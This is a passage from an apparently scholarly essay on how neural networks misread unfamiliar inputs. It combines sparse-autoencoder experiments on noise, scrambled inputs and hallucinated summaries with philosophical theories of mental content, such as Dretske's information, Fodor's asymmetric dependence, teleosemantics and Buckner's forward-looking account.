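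Suresh and colleagues also trained a second set of autoencoders on noise from a different random start. Of all the features in either set, 35% appeared in both in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. The researchers take the dip as a sign that the model explores more possible concepts in its middle layers. But autoencoders trained on ordinary inputs also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features recurred between two autoencoders trained on the same language-model activations. For two equally large sets, that is about 18% of all the features in either set, so an overlap of 14% is not especially low.

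Even if the interpretation is correct, the experiment shows only that the network finds meaning in random noise, which has no content to misread. Concepts that become active without any evidence may also become active when the evidence has an unfamiliar form, such as a hidden word, but the word might instead steer the network towards the right concept.

### Scrambled pictures and text

Scrambled inputs are closer to misreading because they keep some of their content. A text with its words in random order still contains much information about its topic. Suresh and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from ordinary photographs and text, then counted how many features were active when they scrambled the inputs.

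Cutting pictures into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and rearranging them raised the average count in layer 6 by 38, from 966 to 1,004. The increase was 8 or less in every other layer. Shuffling the words of a text one by one raised the count in layer 9 of Pythia-160m, a small language model, from 68 to 149. When the researchers instead shuffled intact passages of 30 words, the count was 71.

The count more than doubles for text but rises by at most about 4% for pictures. The picture autoencoders were also hardly sparse. They used 966 active features to describe a list of only 768 numbers, so the exact count may be a poor measure of how many concepts the model uses.

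In both cases, the autoencoder itself may be processing activations unlike those it was trained on. It was trained to describe activations from ordinary inputs with few features, so it may need more features to approximate the activations that shuffled inputs produce, even if the model is not using any additional concepts. The noise experiment trained its autoencoders on noise but then applied them to photographs, which were not in their training data. Whatever the cause, an unusual feature count could still be a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

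Some evidence links the number of active features to errors. A simple classifier using the number in layer 6 could predict whether CLIP would mislabel an image, with an AUC of 0.648 for photographs and 0.613 for shuffled pictures. This is better than guessing but too weak to identify individual errors reliably.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite pattern, with harder inputs producing more concentrated activations. The researchers measured how much of the total squared activation in a language model's last layer came from the largest 10% of activations. This share grew when mathematics problems were harder, when questions had more answer choices, and when a text was longer or contradicted what the model had learned. They also trained a small model from scratch and found that its activations first became more concentrated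 and then spread out again as it mastered its training data.

The two results can both be true. Jin and colleagues measured the activations directly in the last layer and found little change in the middle layers, while Suresh and colleagues counted autoencoder features and found the largest increases in the middle. A difficult mathematics problem is also usually normal text, unlike shuffled words. But because the results disagree, neither "more features" nor "fewer features" describes how networks respond to unfamiliar inputs in general.

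The increase in features is also compatible with default answers. If an input weakly activates many features that favour different labels, their effects may mostly cancel out, leaving the output close to the default. If one familiar feature dominates, as the wrinkle detector may have done with the noisy faces, the network would confidently misread the input. None of these studies followed the same inputs from the features to the output to test this.

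### Features that predict invented content

Suresh and colleagues did connect features to outputs in a different task. They had Gemma 2B-IT, a small language model, summarise 1,006 articles. A separate model then scored each summary from 0 (fully faithful to the article) to 1 (mostly invented). For each article, the researchers recorded each feature's highest activation while Gemma processed the text, and used these values to predict the summary's score.

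Features in layer 11 predicted the scores best. On articles not used to fit the prediction method, they explained about 27% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.27) and identified whether a summary scored above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Features in layer 18 had no predictive value. The predictive information was therefore available before the model began writing, but the features didn't necessarily cause the inventions, because an article that is hard to summarise could both activate certain features and lead to errors.

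To test for a causal effect, the researchers took the ten of layer 11's 16,384 features that contributed most to the predictions and set them to zero while the model processed each article. In the quarter of cases with the worst original scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One original summary gave a review of elderly care in Wales a completion date that the article never mentioned, and the new summary left the date out.

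This shows that the intervention changed the summaries, but not that these ten features were responsible for the inventions. The researchers selected the cases for their extremely high scores, so almost any change to the summaries could have lowered the average. They did not report suppressing ten random features for comparison. The scores also reflected faults other than invention, since one of the largest improvements came from replacing a vague moral about staying positive with an account of the boy whose illness the article described.

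The articles were ordinary prose, so the experiment links certain features to unfaithful summaries of familiar inputs. Suresh and colleagues did not test whether the same features become active when an article is in an unfamiliar form, such as a cipher or unusual tokens.

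## Why carrying information is not enough for being right or wrong

So far, people have supplied the standard for which readings are wrong. On an influential definition of what a signal carries, information cannot replace them, because no signal carries false information. If an activation inside a network carries the information that a picture shows a dog, then the activation never occurs without a dog, so it can never be a case of the network wrongly indicating one.

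### What a single signal carries

Mutual information, as an average, can't identify what a single message reports, such as a stroke or a wedding. Dretske's definition, which applies to single signals, comes from his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

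P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is the thing the signal is about, F is a property such as being hot, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left if the probability that some is left, given the gauge's reading, is 1. The second condition excludes anything the receiver could have known without the signal.

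The information a signal carries can depend on what the receiver already knows. In a chess game, the news that a knight is not on one square also carries the information that it is on a second square, but only for a player who knows that all the other squares it could have reached are occupied.

The probabilities must come from a lawful connection, not coincidence. If two rooms are both at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries information only about that room, because its reading depends on the temperature there and not next door.

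Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 91% likely that a machine is hot and 91% likely that it is running would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that the machine is hot and running, since the probability of both could be below 0.9. Information could also get lost in copying. If a message makes it 91% likely that an alarm rang, and the alarm makes it 91% likely that there was a fire, the message may make a fire less than 90% likely, although each step met the 0.9 threshold. Finally, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that the ball is red, so it would be odd to say they have the information that it is.

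It follows that information is never false. If the probability that a machine is hot is 1 given the signal, then the machine is hot. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

A signal also carries many pieces of information. One that carries the information that a shape is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. The definition doesn't determine which of these the signal means.

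### Channel conditions and the swapped lamp

No real instrument seems to meet such a strict standard. A voltmeter's spring could weaken or the resistance of its leads could change, making the needle point to the wrong number. Dretske replies that talk of information always takes some conditions as fixed. He calls these the channel conditions and gives departures from them a probability of zero. Similarly, people call a refrigerator empty although it contains air and dust. He argues that if every logical possibility counted, no signal would carry any information. He accepts that deciding which conditions are stable enough to count as fixed is partly a pragmatic matter.

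In the earlier lamp example, the wiring is a channel condition. Red carried the information that the machine was hot until an electrician swapped the wires. After the swap, if the new wiring is just as stable, the probability that the machine is cold given a red lamp is 1, so red carries the information that the machine is cold. This is true even if nobody knows about the swap, because Dretske treats information as objective and independent of anyone's ability to extract it. The only fault is that the model's rule for reading the lamp is out of date.

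The result is different if one machine in 100 has swapped wires and nobody knows which. The probability of "hot" given red is then 0.99, so on Dretske's definition red carries no information about the temperature, even on the 99 machines with normal wiring. The mutual information between lamp and temperature is still about 0.92 bits.

An unfamiliar form is a changed channel in this sense: the content may be ordinary, but it reaches the reader by a different route. A word once drawn in sharp outlines may now appear in soft shading, or a weight once given in grams may now be given in ounces. Sometimes the new channel produces signals that the reader has never met, and the old rule may have no useful answer. Other times it produces familiar signals that now come from different sources, and the old rule gives a definite wrong answer. In the cipher rot-13, for example, "tang" becomes "gnat" and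 "gnat" becomes "tang". Someone who doesn't notice the code will take each word for the other, as the model does with the two colours, even though the coded text completely determines the original.

*Covariance II*, in Cummins (1989), takes an example from nature from a later paper of Dretske's. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards towards magnetic north, and the bacteria there swim north, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere have reversed magnets and swim south, which also takes them down. A southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up to the surface and dies. The direction of its magnet is still lawfully connected with the direction of safe water, but its behaviour suits the opposite connection.

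The bacterium's magnet and the model's response to red each carry only true information about their surroundings, so the definition of information gives no grounds for calling either one wrong.

### The cow that looks like a horse

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "mean". In one sense, spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. In the other sense, the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has measles, so it can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that thoughts must have content of this second kind, and that causal theories try to explain such content in terms of causes and effects, without relying on anyone's prior ability to mean things.

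The simplest proposal is that a state means whatever reliably causes it. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, argued that theories of this kind have trouble explaining how anything could ever be false. His objection became known as the disjunction problem. Suppose that horses trigger a state H in an animal or a network, and that a cow on a dark night triggers it too:

1. A state means whatever reliably causes it.
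2. Horses reliably cause H.
3. Cows on dark nights also reliably cause H.
4. Therefore H means "horse or cow on a dark night".
5. The animal in the field tonight is a cow on a dark night.
6. Therefore H is true of that animal, and there has been no mistake.

The same argument applies to a toy horse, a blow to the head or a picture of random noise. Whatever triggers H becomes part of its meaning, so every apparent error counts as a correct use of a broader concept.

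Denying the third premise on the grounds that cows trigger H only now and then doesn't help much. Cummins replies that a cow will trigger H reliably in circumstances described in enough detail. Some errors are also systematic, as when a person takes every shrew for a mouse. The first premise therefore has to change. A causal theory needs a way to separate the causes that determine a state's meaning from its other causes without using the notion of meaning.

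*Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) treats explaining how error is possible and explaining what determines content as a single task. *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, from the same encyclopedia, adds that the problem can arise even without error. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs, and they aren't mistaken. A theory still has to explain why their thought is about dogs rather than about anything that is either a dog or a question. This version of the problem should be common in language models, which process the word "dog" with no dog nearby.

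Feature labels have the same weakness. If researchers call a feature "dog" because photographs of dogs activate it most, but random noise also activates it, the causes alone don't show whether the feature is wrong about the noise or represents something that dogs and the noise share. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Fodor's problem to the claim that large models are converging on a common picture of reality. The evidence for this claim is that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren argue that such correlations can't determine what any internal state represents, or distinguish a correct representation from an error. They also cite a proof that larger models have more chance correlations between activations and properties of the world.

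*What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) describes a network that has learned to judge age from wrinkles and calls a young face with painted wrinkles "old". Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya argue that the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, since it detected wrinkles that are there. If the explanation Kang and colleagues suggest is right, the network that overestimated people's ages in their noisy photographs was in a similar position. Its answers about age were wrong, but its internal state may have been a correct response to uneven texture.

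### Fixing content during learning

Dretske's solution is that a state gets its content while the system is learning and keeps it afterwards. He compares internal states to the symbols on a map. A patch of blue means water because map-makers use blue to carry that information, and it still means water where a careless map-maker has used it for dry land. Nobody assigns such a role to a brain state, but Dretske thinks learning has the same effect. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, correcting the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure has occurred, this time without the information it developed to carry, so the child has falsely represented the aeroplane as a bird.

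For this to work, the signals during learning must be good enough to deliver the information, a requirement Fodor quotes from Dretske's book. On this view, H comes to mean "horse" because the learner saw horses clearly in daylight, and applying H to the cow at night is an error because it happened after learning.

Training examples usually share more than one property, so the theory must also explain which of those properties the learner has picked up. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, for instance, but a child who has learned to recognise water has not learned to recognise oxygen. Dretske answers that the content depends on which properties of the signals cause the child's response. We can find out which ones do by testing the child with things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust or air. Researchers use much the same method when they test a classifier on pictures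 that have only one of two properties that always occurred together in training.

The boundary between learning and use is clearer for networks than for children. A standard objection to drawing this boundary is that people never stop learning, and use words correctly and incorrectly long before they settle on a meaning, so there is no principled point at which content becomes fixed. Developers usually stop changing a network's weights before they release it. They may train it further later, but each version has a training end date.

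Fodor's more serious objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies no matter when learning stops. Suppose that no cow at night happened to appear during training, but that one would have triggered the state H if it had appeared just before training ended. Information in Dretske's sense depends on what would have happened as well as on what did happen, so H was already responsive to horses or cows at night during training. A cow at night that triggers H later is therefore another correct instance.

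A defender of the theory can reply that the teacher would have corrected the mistake. In a network that learns from labelled pictures, the label "cow" would have increased the error, and the training procedure would have adjusted the weights. But the adjustment is a correction only if "cow" was the right label, and someone who wanted a detector of large farm animals would have labelled the same picture differently. The reply seems to depend on what the teacher intended, and intentions already have content, which the theory was supposed to explain. The defender could appeal to the physical process of adjustment instead, but the explanation would then rest on what training shapes a state to do, which is closer to an account based on function.

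Cummins also objects that learners rarely become perfect. If H must occur only with horses throughout the learning period, few actual learning periods will qualify, and a theory with this requirement may have nothing to apply to. The same problem arises for networks, because they make errors on their own training examples and some of the labels are wrong.

The learning-period account gives the verdict most people would expect about the lamp. Let R be the model's internal state when the lamp is red. During training, R occurred only when the machine was hot, so R means "hot", and it is false when the red lamp triggers it after the swap. Fodor's objection applies here too, since a red lamp would also have triggered R if the electrician had swapped the wires during training. But Dretske has a better answer in this case, because the wiring was fixed throughout training and so swapped wires were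 not a possibility that counted. He couldn't as easily say this about darkness, because it comes every night.

This answer needs an extra assumption, though, which is that the conditions of training take priority over the present ones. The wiring is now fixed in its new position, and the definition of information does not favour the old position over the new one. The assumption may be reasonable, because the model acquired its rule under the training conditions, but it concerns the model's history and not what the lamp now carries.

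### One cause that depends on another

Fodor tried to explain what H means without appealing to history or ideal conditions. He observed that cows at night cause H only because horses do, whereas horses would cause H even if cows never did. In his theory of asymmetric dependence, H means "horse" if three conditions hold. First, it is a law that horses cause H. Second, anything else that causes H does so only because horses do, and the effect of horses does not depend on that other cause. Third, the dependence holds at a single time and does not merely describe how the connections came about.

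Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* restates the idea in terms of possible situations. Some situation in which only horses trigger H is closer to reality than any in which other things trigger H and horses do not. The theory seems to give the right result for the cow, because a learner who became better at telling the animals apart would stop responding to cows with H but would still respond to horses with it.

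Cummins questions whether the dependence runs in only one direction. He uses mice and shrews, but the argument is the same for horses and cows. Cows at night trigger H because they look like horses. An animal can therefore stop triggering H either because it no longer looks like a horse or because that look no longer triggers H.

| Change | Do horses trigger H? | Do cows at night trigger H? |
|---|---|---|
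| The horse-like look stops triggering H | No | No |
| Cows no longer look like horses at night | Yes | No |
| Horses no longer look like horses, perhaps because of a disfiguring disease | No | Yes |

In the last row, horses have stopped triggering H but cows have not, which the theory rules out. The asymmetry follows only if we assume that horses would stop triggering H as the first row describes, and that cows would stop as the second row describes. Cummins concedes that a defender could add these assumptions to the theory, but doubts that the result would still explain why H means "horse".

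Two other objections are especially hard to answer for networks. The first, as the encyclopedia reports it, is that if an electrode in the brain can trigger H directly, its effect doesn't depend on horses, so the second condition fails. With people this is mostly a thought experiment, but researchers routinely change a network's activations directly, as Suresh and colleagues did when they steered an image model.

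The other objection concerns the stages between the horse and the state H. A horse affects an image classifier only through a pattern of pixels, and the same pattern would trigger H even if there were no horse. H therefore seems to depend first on pixel patterns, and if it means "one of these patterns", it is never wrong. Boghossian gives Fodor's reply that almost any sight or sound can make a person think of a cow, given suitable background beliefs, so there is no definite list of patterns for the thought to mean. This reply is weaker for a classifier with fixed weights. Such a classifier accepts pictures of one size with a limited number of possible values for each pixel, so it can receive only finitely many pictures, and its weights determine which of them trigger H. There is therefore a definite list of these pictures, although it is too long to write out.

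The theory's third condition decides the case of the swapped lamp. Fodor included it because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food", so past dependence can't be enough. On the rewired machine, heat and R were connected only in the past. A hot machine now turns the lamp blue and doesn't trigger R, so nothing can depend on a present connection between them. The remaining candidates for what R means are "cold" and "the lamp is red". Both are true when R occurs, so R isn't an error, which is the opposite of the verdict from the learning period.

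The word "hot" on the model's screen would still be wrong, because English speakers determine what "hot" means. The theories differ on whether anything inside the model is also wrong.

### Signals that only raise probabilities

Other philosophers give up Dretske's requirement of certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called the requirement a mistake, although not one that is fatal to Dretske's general plan. Brian Skyrms, and Andrea Scarantino together with Gualtiero Piccinini, have since developed accounts on which a signal can carry information about a condition by changing its probability. Skyrms measures the change for each possible condition by

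log₂(P(condition | signal) / P(condition))

A positive number means that the signal makes the condition more probable, and a negative number means that it makes the condition less probable.

Suppose that hot and cold are equally likely and that a faulty sensor makes the lamp show the right colour only nine times out of ten. For Dretske, this lamp carries no information about the temperature. On Skyrms's measure, red carries log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits in favour of "hot" and log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits for "cold". When the lamp is red and the machine is cold, the signal has raised the probability of "hot", which is false. The signal can therefore mislead regardless of what any reader does with it.

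If carrying information only requires making something more probable, information may not survive copying. One fact can make a second more probable, and the second can make a third more probable, even though the first rules out the third. For example, if a die shows 4, it certainly shows 2, 3 or 4. Knowing only that it shows 2, 3 or 4 raises the probability that it shows 3 or less from one half to two thirds, but knowing that it shows 4 reduces that probability to zero. Dretske required certainty partly to prevent such failures.

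A more basic difficulty is that something can mislead without being false. Weather that makes rain 60% likely isn't false if the day stays dry. The disjunction problem also arises again. Suppose that, in some field at night, H raises the probability that an animal is a horse from 10% to 60% and the probability that it is a cow from 10% to 30%. If the animal is a cow, H has raised the probability of both the truth and the falsehood. Calling H wrong requires a reason to treat "horse" as its content. One possible reason is that "horse" has the largest proportional increase, to six times its earlier probability. But "horse or cow" ends up more probable, at 90%, and would be true. The probabilities don't determine whether to assign content by proportional increase or by final probability.

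Whether the swapped lamp misleads depends on which machines the probabilities are taken from. If they are taken from the rewired machine after the swap, red carries 1 bit in favour of "cold" and misleads nobody who knows those probabilities. If they are taken from a population in which one machine in 100 has swapped wires, red makes "hot" 99% likely, and on a swapped machine its value for the true condition, "cold", is log₂(0.01/0.5) ≈ −5.64 bits. This equals the fixed model's gain over guessing, because the model assigns the same probabilities. If they are taken from the machines used in training, red also favours "hot" and misleads after the swap. The best reason for choosing the training machines is that the model learned its rule from them, but no measure of the information in the lamp includes how the model learned its rule.

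## What could make a network's reading wrong by its own standard

Function-based theories of content, which philosophers call teleosemantics, explain false representation as a failure of function. A heart that stops beating has failed because hearts are for pumping blood. In the same way, a state whose function is to represent horses is wrong if it occurs when there is no horse. These theories therefore depend on how a part came to be there, which measures of information leave out.

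### Where functions come from

On the most common view, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but the noise did not help any ancestor survive, so making it is not a function of the heart. Learning can also give parts functions, by keeping what worked. The standard a function sets is a fact about history, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defenders of these theories don't claim that a heart morally ought to pump.

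Training could play the same role in a network, because it keeps weight changes that reduce error. But it can be hard to say which function a history of selection has produced. Dretske later proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and his example of magnetic bacteria shows the difficulty. Someone with a bar magnet can lead the bacteria up to water where the oxygen kills them. The bacteria's own magnets are then wrong if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but right if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, because the magnets indicated low-oxygen water by indicating the field's direction.

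### What a frog's brain state means

Frogs shoot out their tongues at flies, but also at small dark pellets. Philosophers disagree about whether the brain state that triggers the tongue is false when a pellet causes it.

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the part of the system that uses the state. She holds that every representation passes from a producer to a consumer and that selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, for example, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so a splash means danger at that place and time. Many splashes can be false alarms, as long as splashes coincided with danger often enough for diving to be beneficial overall. In the frog, the visual system is the producer, and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer. That mechanism helped ancestral frogs only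 when it caught food. The state therefore means "food there", and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

In Karen Neander's theory, a state represents the kind of cause that the system was selected to respond to by producing that state. Frogs cannot see whether something is nutritious, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had. It favoured a response to small, dark, moving things because these were often food. The state therefore means "something small, dark and moving", which is true of a moving pellet but false of an experimenter's hand, so a brain-damaged frog that snaps at the hand misrepresents it.

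Light from the fly and activity in the frog's retina also help cause the state. Neander excludes them by adding that if the system responds to one cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, the state represents the more distant cause.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, recognises several sources of function, including natural selection, learning with feedback, and contribution to the organism's own survival. According to the Encyclopedia, the theory requires one of these processes to have stabilised an outcome that the system produces in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. The system's internal states must also have relations to the world, such as correlations or a map-like structure, that help produce the outcome. Deliberate design can replace a stabilising history. Shea's theory suits networks because it covers learning and doesn't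 require a clean division into producers and consumers. It otherwise resembles Millikan's, so it would presumably also imply that the frog's state is about food.

Critics say that Millikan's theory gives states contents that are too specific. An infected fly harms a frog, so the frog's state on seeing a fly might have to mean "food that is not infected". Millikan replies that the visual system receives no signals about infection and so can't have the function of reporting it. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which evolved to enjoy the sight of red and therefore climb a hill each morning. Selection favoured the trait only because it keeps them away from predators in the valley. For Millikan, their state means that there are fewer predators this way, although a kimu might be unable to recognise a predator and would approach a group of them around a red flag. For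 Neander, it means "red", which seems more natural. But her theory covers only perception, and it still has to be linked to an account of thoughts about things that can't cause them, such as tomorrow.

### Pressure on the eye and other tests

Pressing gently on a closed eye can make a person see a patch of light, because the pressure activates retinal cells that normally respond to light. If a brain state meant whatever caused it, the state caused by the pressure would mean "light or pressure" and would be true, which is the disjunction problem again. Function-based theories avoid this result because the parts of the brain that use the state helped our ancestors when there was light, and selection favoured the visual system for responding to light. Without Neander's added condition, the state might mean only that certain retinal cells are active, which would be true.

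*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes visual hallucinations as internal states that cause responses appropriate to things that are not there. A person who knows about the pressure won't look for a lamp, but the visual state is still false. One part of a system can therefore be wrong without the whole system being deceived.

The table compares how Millikan's and Neander's theories apply to these cases and to two from earlier sections, the swapped lamp and the age-guessing network that may have mistaken noise in photographs for wrinkles.

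| Case | Millikan | Neander |
|---|---|---|
| Frog snaps at a moving pellet | False, because there is no food | True, because the pellet is small, dark and moving |
| Damaged frog snaps at a hand | False | False |
| Pressure on the eye looks like light | False | False |
| Red lamp triggers the "hot" state after the swap | False | False |
| Noise triggers the "old" state | False | False |

On Neander's account, the results in the last two cases depend on what caused the familiar signal during training. Heat made the lamp red, and ageing causes wrinkles, so the model responded to heat or age by responding to the signal. Being nutritious doesn't make a fly small and dark, so the frog's state can't be about food in the same way. If this is right, the age-guessing network made a mistake by its own standard and did not merely detect texture correctly.

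Tying content to history faces a well-known objection. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact copy of himself that forms by accident. Standard function-based theories imply that Swampman's brain states have no content because they have no history of selection. Likewise, if a random number generator happened to produce a trained network's weights, the resulting network would give the same answers as the trained one but could not misrepresent anything. Some philosophers accept this. Others, such as Bence Nanay, define a trait's function by what it would contribute to the organism's fitness, rather than by its history.

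### Ambiguous features or mistaken networks

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue by johnswentworth and Petersen (2025) on the forum LessWrong, applies these ideas to interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Suppose a network has a direction in its activations for horses, and a cow at night activates it because the network misrepresents the cow as a horse. An image generator that starts from a noisy picture of the cow might then produce a clean picture of a horse.

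In this example, the direction represents only horses, and the network is wrong when the direction is active for a cow. A researcher who looks for correlations will find that it is active for horses and some cows, and would usually conclude that it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. johnswentworth and Petersen argue that correlations in a trained network can't distinguish these possibilities. If training shaped the direction to be active when horses are present, it represents horses even when it is active for something else. Researchers would therefore have to study both what training selected the direction for and what it does now. johnswentworth does not insist that this theory is right, only that it addresses error at all.

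Several replies to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* challenge the idea that selection can supply what correlations leave out.

One reader proposes locating the error in predictions. If the horse state leads an observer to expect a horse when someone switches on a torch, and the torch reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer instead expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe the state. Researchers can test this without knowing the network's history. The proposal also covers mistakes about things that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as taking a comet for a star. But a network's expectation of brown fur is another internal state, and a theory still has to explain why that state is about fur. The proposal works best where a prediction can be compared directly with a later input,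 such as the next word or the next frame of a video.

Another reader points out that selection may never have acted on the relevant case. If no ancestor ever saw a cow at night, selection never opposed responding to one as a horse. This is a serious problem for unfamiliar forms, which training did not cover. Millikan has a partial answer. She looks at the occasions when the state helped its users. If it helped only when there were horses, it means "horse", even if no cow at night ever caused an error. However, "horse" and "thing that looks like a horse" would fit those occasions equally well if everything that looked like a horse was one. Millikan would choose "horse" because the presence of a horse explains why the response was useful. Whether a state deep inside a network has such an explanation depends on what later layers do with that state.

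Some readers also object that training selects whole networks, not their individual parts. A network could recognise objects perfectly using parts that each respond to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, if later layers combined them correctly. Later layers might also correct the errors of an apparent horse detector. The objection is partly right. Training does select individual parts, because it usually calculates how a change in each weight would affect the error. But that calculation depends on the current values of all the other weights, so a part can have the function of contributing to a correct answer without having a function that matches any human word. Researchers need to show that later layers use a state as a sign of horses before they can call that state an error when a cow causes it.

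### Predicting text and being right about horses

Training may also set the wrong task. Petersen notes that a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting its text very well. The statement is false to a reader who knows English, but training selected the model for predicting words, and by that standard the output may not be an error.

Baker and colleagues raise a similar question about people who see faces in electrical outlets. A brain area's response to an outlet is an error if the area's task is to find other people, but correct if its task is to find anything with a face-like shape. They point out that researchers often assume a task when they interpret such a response, and that researchers can't tell from the measurements alone which task is right.

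For a language model, the worry is strong when the question is whether a statement about the world is true, but weaker when it is whether the model has misread its input. Suppose a state helps a model predict the rest of a passage about horses. Later layers can use the state successfully when the passage is about horses, whether or not the horses exist, so on Millikan's theory it might mean "this text is about horses". It would be true of a novel about a horse and false of an article about cows that the model had misread as being about horses. GPT-4's reading of "otters" as "others" in a coded message could be an error of this kind, because a model that expects a message about other people will be worse at predicting one about otters.

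Training rewards average success, which complicates even this case. Replacing strange words with likelier ones usually corrects typing errors, so training may have favoured the habit that produced "others". But a habit can be useful overall and still produce false readings. Baker and colleagues give the example of an animal that often flees when there is no predator, because fleeing needlessly is much less harmful than failing to flee. On Millikan's theory, the animal's state can still mean "predator" when there is none. By the same reasoning, we can say that a model did what training encouraged and still misread the message.

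Most chat models are also further trained on instructions and human preferences, which may give their states additional functions. If developers rewarded a model for accurate transcripts, the case that it has the function of reading correctly is stronger than for a model that only learned to continue text. But the further training does not settle what the model should do with forms that were not included in either stage of training.

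### Content that depends on future correction

One reply to the LessWrong argument is to look at future selection. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse may stop making the mistake after a friend tells them, "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns." Buckner (2022) develops a detailed theory of this kind in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*.

Buckner starts from a dilemma for Dretske. Requiring a perfect correlation during learning makes the content definite, but real learners rarely achieve one, as Cummins also objected. If a looser correlation is enough, too many contents qualify. For example, a state that controls a bird's pecking may correlate with houseflies, flies in general, prey and small dark specks. Dretske warned, in a passage Buckner quotes, that without a definite function one can always excuse a system's errors by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

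Buckner proposes that a state represents whatever property in the system's environment it would come to indicate better through error-correction, if error-correction changed the state at all. His three-year-old daughter called a tiger at the zoo a "big kitty". Her idea of a cat included fur, whiskers and a tail, all of which tigers have. But children reliably learn to tell cats and tigers apart, so on his account her idea was already about cats, and she was wrong about the tiger.

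The correction must come from the system's own predictions. Buckner illustrates this with a network that predicts the next state of its own input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. It has fewer internal units than inputs, so it can't memorise everything and has to group inputs that lead to the same results and separate those that lead to different ones. Over time, its internal states tend to settle on groups of features that really occur together, such as those of an animal species.

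Buckner argues that a system needs only expectations to detect its own error. It doesn't have to know what its state means, a requirement that would make the account seem circular. A system that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it has evidence of a mistake, although nobody has told it what a duck is. Not every change counts as an improvement, because a bad change leads to more failed predictions and is unlikely to last.

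Buckner excludes supervised learning because whoever supplies the right answers has already decided what the learner's states should mean. An image classifier trained only on labels therefore doesn't qualify. A language model comes closer to qualifying during its initial training, since the text itself supplies the next word. After release, its weights usually stay fixed, so it may repeat the same error indefinitely. Buckner says frogs lack this kind of content because they apparently never learn to ignore pellets. A released model that can't correct itself is in a similar position, although some models can revise a reading within a conversation when later text contradicts it.

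The theory also leads to experiments. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to watch through a peephole while an experimenter hid food, which the birds could then steal. Later, the ravens hid their own food in a room with an open peephole while a loudspeaker played another raven's sounds. They guarded their food as they did when another bird could see them, though no other bird was visible. Buckner concludes that they represented seeing, and not just the direction of another bird's gaze. A comparable experiment would test whether a network extends what it has learned about a word to a new way of drawing the word, without examples of the correct answer.

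In the swapped lamp case, the theory can leave the meaning of the model's "hot" state indefinite. If the model kept learning after the swap, it could correct itself in two ways. It could change the state's trigger to blue, in which case the state would have meant "hot" all along and been wrong about the red lamp. Or it could keep the trigger and change how later steps use the state, in which case the state would have been a correct sign of cold and only the later steps would have been wrong. Both corrections would make the model's answers equally good, so what the state meant before any correction depends on which weights learning would be more likely to change.

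### Information, use and the possibility of error

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list three criteria, based on earlier work by Harding, for saying that an internal state represents a property P in some task:

1. Information: the state carries information about P.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the state could misrepresent P.

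They illustrate these with a task in which someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. A simple procedure is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the results. Suppose the second pair is two faces, and call its result B. B carries information about whether the faces have the same expression, and the final answer depends on it. If a researcher forces B to "different" while both faces are smiling, B is wrong and the answer will normally be wrong too.

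To find such a variable in a network, the researchers use causal abstraction. Roughly, a simple procedure describes a network correctly if changing a variable in the procedure and making the corresponding change inside the network always have matching effects. The change inside the network may involve a pattern across many units. This test covers the first two criteria well because it shows that the information is there and that it affects the answer.

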